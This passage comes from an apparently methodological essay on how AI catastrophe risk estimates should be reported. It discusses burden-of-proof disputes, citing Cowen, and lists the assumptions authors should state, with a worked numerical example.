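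The burden of proof is open to dispute, since mistaken caution does harm too. In the interview announced in Cowen (2023), *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen says that worriers need to make a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state. He disagrees with them about how bad each kind of error would be as well as about probabilities, and the two disagreements are easy to confuse. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* makes the same observation about philosophers who dismiss AI risk, because it often isn't clear whether they think the risk is negligible or think people should ignore a risk that isn't negligible.

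### What to publish with an estimate

A reader can check how an author counted unknown cases if the author states:

1. which catastrophes and which ways of surviving the estimate describes, with a probability for each group, so that u is visible;
2. a value or range for r, the evidence for it, and the similar cases or way of counting behind it;
3. whether unlisted safeguards are already included in the other figures or only in r;
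4. the period and kinds of catastrophe that the estimate covers;
5. whether any presumption is about what will happen or about who has to prove what before acting.

Writers who use chains most often omit s. They can usually say which step fails in a future that their chain counts as safe, but not why people survive in it. Writers who presume catastrophe most often omit r, along with the premises that a phrase like "by default" stands for. Either could write, for example, "The catastrophes I describe have a probability of 5%, and the ways of surviving have 60%. I think 5 to 30% of the remaining futures end in catastrophe, so my estimate is 7 to 16%." A reader who thinks 80% of the remaining futures end in catastrophe could then calculate a risk of 33% and argue with the writer about that share alone.
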